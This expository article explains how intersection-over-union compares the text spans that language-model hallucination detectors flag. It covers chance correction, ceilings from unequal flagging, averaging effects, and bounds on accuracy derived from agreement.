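# Comparing Hallucination Detectors by Intersection-over-Union of Flagged Text Spans

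## Flagged spans and the intersection-over-union measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent text that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. Researchers call such text a hallucination, and a system that looks for it a hallucination detector. Some detectors judge a response as a whole, while span-level detectors mark the specific words or phrases they classify as hallucinated. Intersection-over-union (IoU) is a common way to compare two sets of marks on the same response. It divides the amount of text marked in both sets by the amount marked in at least one. A score of 0 means the two sets share no text, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

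In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define and measure hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that a statement can be true but unsupported by the source document, or supported by a document that is itself wrong. Datasets differ in whether they annotate false statements or unsupported ones, so detectors built on different datasets may disagree about a phrase for reasons that have little to do with how good either detector is.

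### What a detector takes in and puts out

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in a typical way. The detector receives a user's request, a context (retrieved documents, source code or tool output) and a model's answer, and it returns the character spans in the answer that the request and context do not support. These spans can be very short. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, only the invented name `set_active_device` counts as the error, because the rest of the call is sound. Other detectors receive no context and must rely on a web search, their own knowledge, or signals from the model that wrote the answer.

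A flagged span is a continuous stretch of text that a detector or a human annotator marks, given by its start and end positions. Many records also include a probability. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on a contest about errors in answers to questions on images, includes a sample in which one span runs from character 326 to 335 with probability 0.33 and the next from 335 to 411 with probability 0.67. These probabilities come from pooling several annotators, some of whom evidently marked more text than others. Binarisation converts them into the yes or no that IoU needs for every position. In this sample, the flagged text starts at 335 if a majority of annotators must agree, but at 326 if a single mark is enough. The resulting set of flagged positions is the mask, which does not record where one span stopped and the next began.

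Detectors find spans in different ways. The most direct is to use a judge, another language model that is prompted or fine-tuned to mark the hallucinations in a text. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a Wikipedia passage, a correct answer and a second model's answer, and told it to put tags around whatever did not match. Some teams use several models. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one model propose spans and three others vote on them, while the system in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) prompts several models in different roles to imitate a crowd of human annotators. The best detector of Kovács and colleagues is also a judge, a small model fine-tuned to list the unsupported strings, which software then looks up in the answer to find their positions.

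A fine-tuned token classifier gives each token of the answer, often only part of a word, a probability of being hallucinated. The detector in *LettuceDetect* (2025) reads the context, question and answer as one sequence, then joins consecutive answer tokens that score above 0.5 into a span. It was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the errors, so where its spans begin and end depends on how those annotators marked them.

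Probes do without a second reader. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, and predicts which tokens are hallucinated. In the simplest version that Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained, the probability for token i is

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

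where h_i is the vector of activations for that token in a layer near the end of the model, w and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training labels cover whole entities such as names, dates and citations, and these are often longer than the mistake. In "born in 2002", as Obeso and colleagues observe, perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. Their training procedure starts by rewarding correct scores on every token and shifts by degrees towards the single highest-scoring token in each labelled span. One would expect such a probe to flag less text than a judge that quotes whole phrases, even where both have noticed the same wrong date.

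Uncertainty methods look for signs that the model was uncertain when it wrote the answer. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) searches a single response for stretches to which the model gave low probability. Lee and Yu (2025), in *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, compute the log-probability of each token with and without retrieved documents, divide the first by the second, and flag the token if the ratio reaches a threshold. Resampling methods such as SelfCheckGPT draw several answers from the model and look for points on which they conflict. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, adapted that idea to mark spans. All of these methods produce graded scores, so the mask depends on the chosen cut-off. The boundaries may also come from a separate system. In *Ask a Local* (2025), the detector picks out words whose scores are well above the average for the answer,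 and a language model then proposes a start and an end, usually so that the span forms a complete name or clause.

The remaining family, sentence-level fact checkers, does not naturally produce spans. Checkers such as FActScore and SAFE rewrite a response as a list of short claims, retrieve evidence for each and decide whether the evidence supports it. Comparing their verdicts with marked text requires projection, the conversion of flags from one unit to another. Rykov and colleagues scored each token by how often it appeared in unsupported claims and flagged those above 0.5. On English answers, this version of FActScore ranked characters from most to least suspect about as well as Focus, an uncertainty method (an average precision of 62 against 64 out of 100), but its IoU was 26 against 46. Projection is one likely cause. Another is that the researchers tuned the cut-off for Focus on separate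 validation data but fixed the one for FActScore in advance.

### From alpine plants to flagged text

The ratio is much older than language models. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert used it in 1884 to score predictions, and the Swiss botanist Paul Jaccard arrived at it independently while comparing the plants of alpine districts. Podani (2021), in *The wonder of the Jaccard coefficient*, traces Jaccard's first calculation to a footnote of 1901. The Trient Basin had 470 species and the Wildhorn Massif 350, with 295 in common. Adding 470 and 350 and subtracting the 295 that this counts twice gives 525 species in all, and 295 divided by 525 is 0.56. In modern notation, for two sets A and B,

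IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where the vertical bars mean the size of a set, ∩ the part the sets share and ∪ everything in either. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for medical data, lists "Jaccard index" and "Tanimoto coefficient" as synonyms.

Computer vision researchers adopted the ratio to judge whether a program had located an object in a photograph. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the IoU of two rectangles is the Jaccard index of their sets of pixels. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, is a retrospective on a contest that counted a detection as correct when its rectangle had an IoU above 50% with the true one. The contest used IoU as a pass mark and calculated its final score from the numbers of passes and failures.

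*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for the passages that language systems give as reasons for their decisions, applied both the formula and the pass mark of 0.5 to text, using tokens instead of pixels. *ToolHACE* (2026) uses a pass mark for hallucinations, counting a predicted span only if its IoU with a reference span is at least 0.75. Hallucination researchers more often report the ratio itself, computed on the masks of whole responses, without a pass mark. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) did this with characters for Mu-SHROOM, a contest in 14 languages that Rykov and colleagues cite as their precedent.

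### A worked example

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Vienna in 1867." has 39 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. The year is right, but the city is wrong because Curie was born in Warsaw. Suppose the reference annotation, the human marking used to score detectors, covers the word "Vienna", and four detectors mark the sentence as follows. Positions count from 0, and a span's end position is the position of the first character after it.

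| Detector | Flagged text | Positions | Characters | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vienna | 24–30 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | born in Vienna | 16–30 | 14 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C | the whole sentence | 0–39 | 39 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| D | 1867 | 34–38 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is the share of the flagged text that lies inside the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the detector flagged. Detector B flagged 14 characters, of which 6 belong to "Vienna", so its precision is 6/14, or 0.43. It flagged the whole reference, so its recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low when either precision or recall is low.

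For any one pair of masks, F1 and IoU determine each other, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). B's F1 of 0.60 gives 0.60/1.40, which is 0.43 again. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, justifies reporting token F1 partly on the grounds that the two measures should rank systems in much the same order. But IoU is always lower than F1 except at 0 and 1, so a reader who compares one study's F1 with another's IoU may see a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

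Detector A's mask coincides with the reference, so the last column also gives A's overlap with the other detectors, which is 0.43 with B, 0.15 with C and 0 with D. A, B and C all flagged the wrong city, while D flagged only a correct date. Yet C and D score 0.10 with each other (4 characters out of 39), not far below the 0.15 for A and C, because C flagged everything, including D's four characters. Under a pass mark of 0.5, B and C would count as failures, the same as D.

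### Three comparisons under one name

IoU is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of spans leaves it unchanged, while precision and recall trade values. You can't tell from an IoU figure who or what produced either set, and researchers use IoU for comparisons that answer different questions.

When IoU compares a detector's spans with a reference annotation, it measures the detector's accuracy, to the extent that the reference is right. Lee and Yu report an average IoU of 0.36 between their detector's spans and human annotations in nine languages. When IoU compares two human annotators, it measures how much they agree on what to mark, but not their accuracy, since both can make the same mistake. Rykov and colleagues had three annotators mark the same 100 English answers and found an average IoU of 0.77 between pairs.

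Papers can also use "IoU" for a different formula. For Mu-SHROOM, Vázquez and colleagues scored the systems with the ordinary ratio, but to get the "IoU" they report for annotator agreement, they took all the text that any annotator marked, calculated the share each annotator had marked, and averaged the shares. If A and B in the Curie example were two annotators, A would have marked 6 of the 14 characters and B all 14, so their agreement would be 0.71, whereas the ordinary ratio is 0.43. A and D, who have no characters in common, would get 0.50 instead of 0. A system's score therefore can't be compared directly with Mu-SHROOM's agreement figures to judge how close the system comes to human level.

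The third comparison is between two detectors, with no reference annotation, so it measures only agreement. Some results reported as accuracy are also comparisons of this kind, because LLM judges now write many reference annotations. GPT-4o marked all the spans in PsiloQA, the dataset of Rykov and colleagues, and its overlap with pooled human marks on the 100 checked answers was 0.71. Kovács and colleagues report an IoU of 0.724 for their detector on the English part of PsiloQA, but this measures how closely their detector reproduces GPT-4o's marks. Those marks are probably good, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer and the source passage when it made them, and the check against humans supports that. They still reflect one detector's choices, including how much of a phrase to flag.

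With a trusted reference, precision and recall help show whether a detector got a low score by flagging too much or by missing the error. They help less between two detectors, because low precision for one is low recall for the other. A and C score 0.15 although both flagged the same false city, while C and D score 0.10 because C flagged everything and D flagged a correct year. These cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone, so interpreting a score between detectors requires working out how much of the shortfall is disagreement about facts and how much is disagreement about boundaries.

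## What the formula counts and what it ignores

Disagreement about facts or boundaries may not explain all of the gap between a score and 1. One detector may flag more text than the other, and the way a researcher averages scores can also change the result. Chance raises scores, because even unrelated detectors can flag some of the same text.

### Unequal flagging sets a ceiling

Suppose one detector flags a share p of a text and another flags a larger share q. They can't have more text in common than the smaller mask contains, and the text that at least one of them flags can't be less than the larger mask. So

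IoU ≤ p / q

Database programmers use this inequality to save time. If a search requires a Jaccard index of at least 0.8, a set of 100 items can only match sets of 80 or more, so the record-matching method in *ShallowBlocker* (2023) skips smaller sets without comparing their contents.

The ceiling can make a trivial difference between detectors look serious. For example, two detectors might rank the 1,000 characters of a response in the same order, from most to least suspect, but the first flags the top 5% and the second the top 20%. All 50 characters that the first flags are among the 200 that the second flags, so the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. The detectors differ only in their cut-offs, and changing one to match the other would raise the IoU to 1.

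Cut-offs matter just as much when one of the two sets of marks being compared is a reference. In *From Formulas to Protocols*, a study of measures for marking regions in images, Pang and Zhao (2026) drew 300 artificial reference masks and made four kinds of flawed prediction for each. At a cut-off of 0.5, the low-confidence predictions had an average IoU of 0.38, the worst of the four kinds. At 0.25 they scored 0.79, the best of the four, and at 0.75 they scored 0 because no pixel reached the cut-off.

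*SHAM-Bench* found that fine-tuned hallucination detectors tend to reproduce the share of hallucinated text in their training data, so the ceiling is likely to limit their IoU with each other. Among the test sets that *SHAM-Bench* combines, that share ranges from 3% of words in RAGTruth's summaries to 47% in an older summarisation dataset. If one detector flagged 3% of a text and another flagged 47%, their IoU could be at most about 0.06.

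Ecologists have a similar problem. Two sites may share few species because each has its own, or because one site is just poorer. *Maximizing regional biodiversity requires a mosaic of protection levels* separates the two cases with formulas that carry over directly to masks. Let a be the number of characters that both detectors flag, b the number that only the first flags, and c the number that only the second flags. Then

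1 − IoU = (b + c) / (a + b + c) = turnover + nestedness

turnover = 2 min(b, c) / (a + 2 min(b, c))

and nestedness is whatever remains. In the example above, a = 50, b = 0 and c = 150, so turnover is 0 and nestedness accounts for the whole shortfall of 0.75. Now suppose two detectors flag 100 characters each and have 40 in common. Their IoU is 40/160, which is 0.25 again, but this time turnover is 0.75 and nestedness is 0. A new cut-off might repair the first pair. The second pair flag the same amount of text and mostly choose different text.

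Zero turnover doesn't prove that two detectors detected the same error. Detectors C and D in the Marie Curie example also have a turnover of 0, because D's mask lies entirely inside C's.

### Overlap by luck

If two detectors flag each position independently of one another, both flag a given position with probability pq, and at least one flags it with probability p + q − pq. The IoU to expect from luck is the ratio of the two:

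chance IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that the average is exactly pq / (p + q − pq), provided one assigns this value to a pair of empty masks, whose ratio would otherwise be 0/0. Any position that at least one party flags is flagged by both with this probability, so the expected shared fraction is the same however many such positions there are.

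| Share flagged by one detector | Share flagged by the other | Highest possible IoU | IoU expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the two limits are equal because one detector flags everything. The score is then the share of the text that the other detector flags, regardless of how accurate that detector is. Heavy flagging by both detectors also raises the lowest possible score. If each flags 80% of a text, they must have at least 60% of it in common, so they can't score below 0.60.

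An IoU of 0.33 is therefore well above chance for two detectors that each flag 10% of the text, but no better than chance for two that each flag half. Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the IoU expected by chance, which gives 0.28 in the first case and 0 in the second. For detectors that flag as much as the human annotators did in *SHAM-Bench*, the formula gives a chance level of about 0.02 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.30 on the older summarisation set.

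The formula treats positions as independent, but positions in flagged text are not. Hallucinations are usually names, dates or clauses, and a detector that flags the "V" of "Vienna" nearly always flags the rest of the word. Most samples in PsiloQA, Rykov and colleagues' dataset, contain exactly one marked span.

If two detectors each flag ten words scattered at random in a 100-word response, their average IoU is about 0.05, and a score of one third or more occurs less than once in a thousand trials. If each detector instead flags a single run of ten words at a random place, the runs don't overlap in about 80% of trials, but when they do, they often share several words. The average IoU rises to 0.08, and a score of one third or more occurs in about 12% of trials. Such a score on a single response would therefore look like strong evidence of agreement if we assume that chance flags are scattered,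 but weak evidence if we assume they come in runs.

Geneticists, who compare marked intervals along a chromosome, have already moved away from the first assumption. In *Efficient Analysis of Annotation Colocalization Accounting for Genomic Contexts*, Gafurov, Vinař and colleagues (2023) argue that choosing positions at random preserves neither the intervals nor their lengths, and that shuffling whole intervals is more faithful. The software package *valr*, for example, shuffles the intervals 100 times, computes the Jaccard index each time, and compares the real index with the results.

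Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation*, applied the same idea to text. Their random model keeps the number and length of each annotator's spans and varies only their positions. In one test, two annotators mark a text of 20 tokens. The first marks three spans of 2, 3 and 4 tokens, and the second marks the same three places with one more token each. Their F1 is 0.86, and the chance level, the F1 expected from random placement, is 0.53. Adding ten tokens that neither annotator marks leaves the F1 at 0.86 but lowers the chance level to 0.35. In the original 20-token text, merging each annotator's three spans into one of the same total length raises the chance level from 0.53 to 0.65. The independent-positions formula would miss this effect because the merger doesn't change the shares p and q. Li and colleagues also prove that the chance level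 falls towards zero when the text is long and the marks are sparse, so chance agreement matters most when answers are short and heavily flagged.

Another way to shuffle is to slide one annotation along the text by a random distance, which also preserves the order of the segments. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) uses this method when comparing repeated annotations of ancient texts.

Even a good shuffle can underestimate chance overlap if both detectors favour the same kind of text. *Mind the gaps* tested 100 pairs of genome annotations that had no connection except that both avoided the unassembled parts of the genome. When the shuffle could place intervals in those parts, the test wrongly found a significant association in 87 of the 100 pairs. Hallucination detectors probably have a similar bias, because few flag "the" or "of" alone and many concentrate on names and numbers. Suppose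 a response has 100 words, of which 20 are names or numbers, and two detectors each flag ten of those 20 at random. Their intersection-over-union will average about 0.33, but shuffling flags across the whole response would give a baseline of about 0.05. A fairer baseline would shuffle flags only among names and numbers.

### Why not use kappa?

Statisticians have long had measures with a correction for luck built in. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement A_o with the agreement A_e expected from luck:

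κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Kappa counts two detectors as agreeing on positions that neither flags, whereas IoU ignores those positions. Suppose two detectors each flag 100 of 1,000 characters and have 50 in common. They agree on those 50 and on the 850 that neither flags, so the observed agreement, A_o, is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance, A_e, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If they each flag 500 and have 250 in common, A_o and A_e are both 0.50 and kappa is 0. The IoU is 0.33 in both cases.

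This is an advantage, but kappa has its own problems. The first pair of detectors in this section, with identical rankings but cut-offs at 5% and 20%, would get a kappa of only 0.35, so different cut-offs still limit the score. The standard calculation of A_e also treats positions as independent, which brings back the problem with runs. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, as Di Eugenio and Glass discuss in *The Kappa Statistic*. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting text, gives an example with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Six of eight ratings carry the same label, yet alpha is just 0.22, because the expected disagreement is low when labels are this lopsided. Hallucination labels are usually lopsided too, since most text is sound.

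Li and colleagues' more basic objection to alpha is that it gives weight to segments nobody marked. In their simulations, this sometimes moved alpha's estimate of expected disagreement in the wrong direction. They prefer to keep F1, which ignores unmarked text, and correct it the way kappa corrects agreement, using the shuffled-span average in place of A_e. The same correction would work for IoU.

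Another option is gamma, which measures agreement when annotators decide both how many segments to mark and where, according to the guide *Counting on Consensus* (2026). Gamma pairs up the two annotators' spans, adds up the differences in position and label, and compares the total with what random annotations would produce. The audio annotation tool *Seshat* (2020) creates the random annotations by cutting an annotation at a random point and swapping the two parts. Gamma also gives credit for near misses. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) cites F1's failure to do so, and its lack of a chance correction, as reasons to report gamma alongside it. Both criticisms also apply to IoU. For example, a detector that flags only the word next to the error scores 0, the same as one that flags a different paragraph.

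Gamma and kappa are harder to interpret than a ratio of lengths, and few hallucination papers report either. IoU is informative enough for comparing two detectors if the researchers also report how much text each detector flagged and the IoU that shuffled spans would get.

### F1, IoU and the effect of averaging

The conversion formula, IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), follows from the definitions. With a, b and c as before, F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c). Subtracting this from 2 gives 2(a + b + c) / (2a + b + c), and dividing F1 by the result gives a / (a + b + c), which is the IoU. IoU rises whenever F1 does, so on a single response the two measures rank any set of detectors in the same order.

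Studies rarely report single responses, however, and averages can come out in a different order. Consider two detectors scored on two responses:

| Detector | F1 on each response | Mean F1 | IoU on each response | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Steady | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.43 and 0.43 | 0.43 |

The steady detector scores higher than the erratic one on F1 but lower on IoU. The two measures are equal at 0 and 1 and differ most, by 0.17, when F1 is about 0.59, so converting to IoU leaves the erratic detector's score unchanged but lowers the steady one's considerably.

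Switching from mean F1 to mean IoU can reverse the ranking of two detectors only if their mean F1 scores are close enough. A detector with a mean F1 of m has a mean IoU between m / (2 − m), if all its scores are equal, and m, if they are all 0 or 1. A detector with a mean F1 of 0.60 therefore has a mean IoU of at least about 0.43, so a lower-ranked rival can overtake it only if the rival's mean F1 is above about 0.43.

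*SHAM-Bench* argues from the conversion formula that F1 and IoU give similar rankings. The formula holds for a single response, but the benchmark ranks detectors by F1 averaged over examples and then over six tasks. Its own results show that this averaging could change the ranking. The detector from *LettuceDetect* has an overall F1 of 0.482, behind a prompted GPT-5-mini at 0.498, and its scores vary far more from task to task. Converting each of the six task averages to IoU and then taking the mean puts *LettuceDetect* ahead, by 0.344 to 0.334. This reversal shows that a gap of this size is too small to guarantee the same ranking under IoU, although the benchmark's actual IoU scores would depend on the individual responses and could differ from these.

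*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, states more cautiously that the two measures should give the same order in most applications, though exceptions are possible in theory. That seems about right for hallucination detectors too, as long as nobody relies on it to rank detectors with close scores.

So far the averages have been macro-averages, which give every response equal weight. The alternative is a pooled score, which adds up the shared text and the combined text over all responses and divides once:

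macro IoU = mean of (I_i / U_i)  pooled IoU = (sum of I_i) / (sum of U_i)

Here I_i is the amount of text that both parties flag in response i, and U_i is the amount that at least one flags. Suppose two detectors flag the same 5 characters in a short answer. In a long answer, they both flag 20 of the 200 characters that at least one of them flags. The macro IoU is the mean of 1 and 0.10, or 0.55. The pooled IoU is 25/205, or 0.12. Both are correct, but a reader who saw only one could conclude that the detectors mostly agree or that they hardly agree at all, depending on which one it was.

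Pooling removes the conflict between F1 and IoU, because each pooled score comes from a single set of totals and the conversion formula applies again. However, responses with a lot of flagged text then dominate the score. In the experiment of Pang and Zhao, one kind of prediction left out small regions. Its macro IoU was 0.69, compared with 0.88 for the best kind, excluding images where both masks were empty. The pooled scores were 0.94 and 0.97, so the omissions made little difference. *RankSEG* (2022), also about images, strongly recommends averaging over separate images. For text, the choice depends on whether the score should describe a typical response, which calls for a macro-average, or a typical stretch of flagged text, which calls for pooling. Macro-averages require a rule for responses in which neither party flags anything, and they count a disagreement about one word in a short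 answer as much as a disagreement about a page.

### Long errors outweigh short ones

Length has the same effect within a response. Suppose a model's medical answer contains a dose with one wrong digit and a false 50-character clause about the drug's history. The reference annotation marks both errors, for a total of 51 characters. A detector that flags only the clause scores 50/51, or 0.98, while one that flags only the digit scores 1/51, or 0.02, even though the wrong digit is the error that could hurt someone.

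Li and colleagues constructed a less extreme case, with a reference of five spans of 3 tokens each and one span of 16. One annotator finds all five short spans and misses the long one, which gives an F1 of 0.65 and an IoU of 15/31, or 0.48. The other finds only the long span and gets an F1 of 0.68 and an IoU of 0.52. The annotator who finds five of the six errors therefore scores lower than the one who finds a single error. Because a long span is easier to hit by luck, the chance correction reverses the order, but only barely (0.303 against 0.301). A rule that counts spans instead of characters would score the first annotator much higher than the second.

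IoU weights each flagged span by its length, so the score between two detectors depends heavily on the longest span either one flags. If both flag the same four wrong dates, at 4 characters each, and one also flags an 84-character sentence, their IoU is 16/100, or 0.16, even though they agree on four of the five spans.

### Differences that leave the score unchanged

Once two masks exist, IoU uses three numbers, a, b and c. Anything that doesn't alter one of them has no effect on the score:

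- Confidence disappears at binarisation, so with a cut-off of 0.5 a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. Pang and Zhao describe a "soft" IoU that works on the probabilities directly. For predictions that put a uniform 0.75 or 0.25 on exactly the right region, it gives 0.75 and 0.25, where ordinary IoU at that cut-off gives 1 and 0.
- Severity has no weight. A misspelt street name and an invented drug interaction count equally if they are equally long.
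- The type of error plays no part. One detector may flag "Vienna" as false and another may flag it as unsupported by the source, and the overlap is still perfect.
- The reason for a flag is missing too. A judge that looked up Curie's birthplace and an uncertainty method that reacted to an unusual word would both get credit for "Vienna".
- The number of separate errors is lost along with the span boundaries. One span over "Vienna in 1876", with a wrong city and a wrong year, would look the same as two adjacent spans. Pang and Zhao moved fixed amounts of correct and incorrect marking around an image, in one block or in several, and the IoU was 0.275 in every layout.

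The formula also excludes text that neither detector flags, since a, b and c count only flagged text. A long and mostly correct response therefore doesn't inflate the score as it would inflate simple percentage agreement. But unflagged text includes the errors that both detectors missed. If a response contains ten false statements and both detectors flag the same one and nothing else, their IoU is 1, as it would be if that statement were the only error.

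## What agreement between two detectors implies about their accuracy

Two detectors can therefore agree perfectly and still miss nine errors out of ten. Their level of agreement does limit how accurate the two can be, because of a geometric property of IoU that holds for any sets of marks.

### Two bounds from the triangle inequality

Subtracting the IoU from 1 gives the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks with no text in common. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two masks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) gives a short proof, and *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026) traces earlier proofs back to 1971.

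Let A and B be the masks of the two detectors, T the mask of all the text in the response that is wrong, and N the number of characters in at least one of the three masks.

1. The distance between A and B is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Replacing |A ∪ B| with N, which is at least as large, can only increase this, so the distance is at most (N − |A ∩ B|) / N.
2. The distance between A and T is the number of characters in exactly one of those masks, divided by |A ∪ T|. Dividing by N instead can only reduce it. The same goes for B and T.
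3. All the fractions now have the same denominator, so only the counts matter. N − |A ∩ B| counts the characters that A and B don't both flag. Where exactly one of them flags a character, T must differ from A or from B. Where neither does, the character belongs to T alone, and T differs from both. So T's differences from A and its differences from B add up to at least N − |A ∩ B|.

Now write J for IoU, so that J(A,T) is the accuracy of detector A. Going from A to B by way of T gives the sum bound:

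J(A,T) + J(B,T) ≤ 1 + J(A,B)

Going from either detector to T by way of the other gives the gap bound:

|J(A,T) − J(B,T)| ≤ 1 − J(A,B)

Low agreement between two detectors limits how accurate they can both be. If their IoU with each other is 0.2, their accuracies add up to at most 1.2, so at least one detector scores 0.6 or less. High agreement means that their accuracies are similar, but not necessarily high. If their IoU is 0.9, their accuracies differ by at most 0.1, but both could be 0.95 or both could be 0.

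The same pair of masks can be accurate or useless depending on where the errors in the text are. Suppose detectors A and B each flag 60 characters, and 20 of those are flagged by both. Together they flag 100 characters, so their IoU is 20/100, or 0.2.

| Text that is truly wrong | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 characters that either flags | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
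| The 60 characters that A flags | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| The 20 characters that both flag | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Other text, which neither flags | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows reach the limit of 1.20, so the sum bound can't be tightened. If all 100 characters are wrong, both detectors have perfect precision but miss some of the errors. If only the shared 20 are wrong, both have perfect recall but flag too much. The IoU is 0.2 in both cases, so a researcher can't use it alone to distinguish them.

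Both bounds also apply to macro-averages, if all the averages cover the same responses, and to pooled scores, which treat the responses as one long text. For a larger group of detectors, adding up the sum bound over all pairs shows that their mean accuracy is at most (1 + mean pairwise IoU) / 2. For example, five detectors with a mean pairwise IoU of 0.2 average 0.6 at best. Kosub's theorem also covers weighted versions of IoU, so the same bounds hold for a measure that counts a wrong dose ten times as heavily as a misspelt street name.

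### Complete disagreement and complete agreement

Suppose a response contains 100 characters of false text, and one detector flags the first 50 while another flags the last 50. Their IoU is 0, but each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.5, which is the highest average accuracy that the sum bound allows for detectors with no overlap. Merging the two masks would flag all the false text, whereas a team that dropped one detector because the two disagreed would miss half of it. Something similar could happen if one detector specialised in dates and the other in quotations.

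This example also shows why the bounds require IoU rather than F1. Each detector has an F1 of 0.67 against the truth, so the two scores sum to 1.33, even though the F1 between the detectors is 0. Anyone starting from published F1 scores on single responses has to convert them to IoU before applying either bound.

At the other extreme, two detectors could both flag only the correct year in the Marie Curie example, giving an IoU of 1 and an accuracy of 0. They might have consulted the same web page with the wrong date, or they might be language models that picked up the same false belief from similar training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such shared mistakes were common enough for model judges to inflate the scores of models less accurate than themselves.

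High agreement is more useful when one detector's accuracy is already known. If A has an accuracy of 0.8 and B has an IoU of 0.95 with A, then by the gap bound B's accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.85, which may be enough to justify replacing an expensive detector with a cheap one. At more typical levels of agreement, the range is too wide to help. The two PsiloQA figures are 0.71 between GPT-4o and the human annotators and 0.724 between GPT-4o and the detector of Kovács and colleagues. These figures come from different answers, but even if they came from the same ones, that detector's IoU with the human marks could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.99.

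### Detectors with different targets

Both bounds apply only when A and B are measured against the same T, and some pairs of detectors have no T in common. Suppose a source document wrongly states that Curie was born in Vienna in 1876, and a model answers, "Marie Curie was born in Vienna in 1867." A detector that looks for contradictions of the source should flag "1867", while one that looks for false statements should flag "Vienna". If they do, each has an accuracy of 1, but their IoU is 0. Their accuracies add up to 2, although the sum bound would allow only 1, because each accuracy is measured against a different T.

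A second use of the triangle inequality extends the bound to this case. Let S be the text that contradicts the source and F the text that is false:

J(A,S) + J(B,F) ≤ 2 + J(A,B) − J(S,F)

When S and F are identical, J(S,F) is 1 and the formula reduces to the sum bound. When S and F have no text in common, the formula sets no limit. If S and F have an IoU of 0.5 and the detectors have an IoU of 0.2, the accuracies can average up to 0.85, compared with 0.6 if S and F were identical. To interpret low agreement between such detectors, a researcher would need to know how much their targets overlap, which requires annotating the same responses for both targets.

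In medical research, Walter and Irwig (1988) warn in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that observers who often depart from the majority are not necessarily less accurate, since they may be using different criteria. Narayanan (2026) gives an example from language models in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. On the same 1,600 summaries, one judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Noise among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the difference, because their combined ratings were reliable. These scores were for whole summaries, but a span detector could also score well against one reference and poorly against another. Even with a single agreed target, T may be imprecise, because human annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends.

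### Estimating accuracy without labels

The bounds limit the possible values of the detectors' accuracy but don't determine the exact value. With at least three detectors and a strong assumption about their mistakes, we can estimate their actual error rates from agreement alone.

Divide a response into units such as words, and let each detector either flag or pass each one. Let e_A and e_B be the shares of words that A and B get wrong, and e_AB the share that both get wrong. With only two possible answers, the detectors agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use this to write their agreement rate as

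a_AB = 1 − e_A − e_B + 2e_AB

If the detectors make mistakes independently, e_AB is e_A × e_B, and the equation becomes

2a_AB − 1 = (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B)

Two detectors give one equation with two unknowns. An agreement rate of 0.82 would fit two detectors that are each wrong on 10% of words, but also a perfect detector and one that is wrong on 18%. A third detector, C, adds one unknown and two equations, which is enough to solve for all three error rates:

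(1 − 2e_A)² = (2a_AB − 1)(2a_AC − 1) / (2a_BC − 1)

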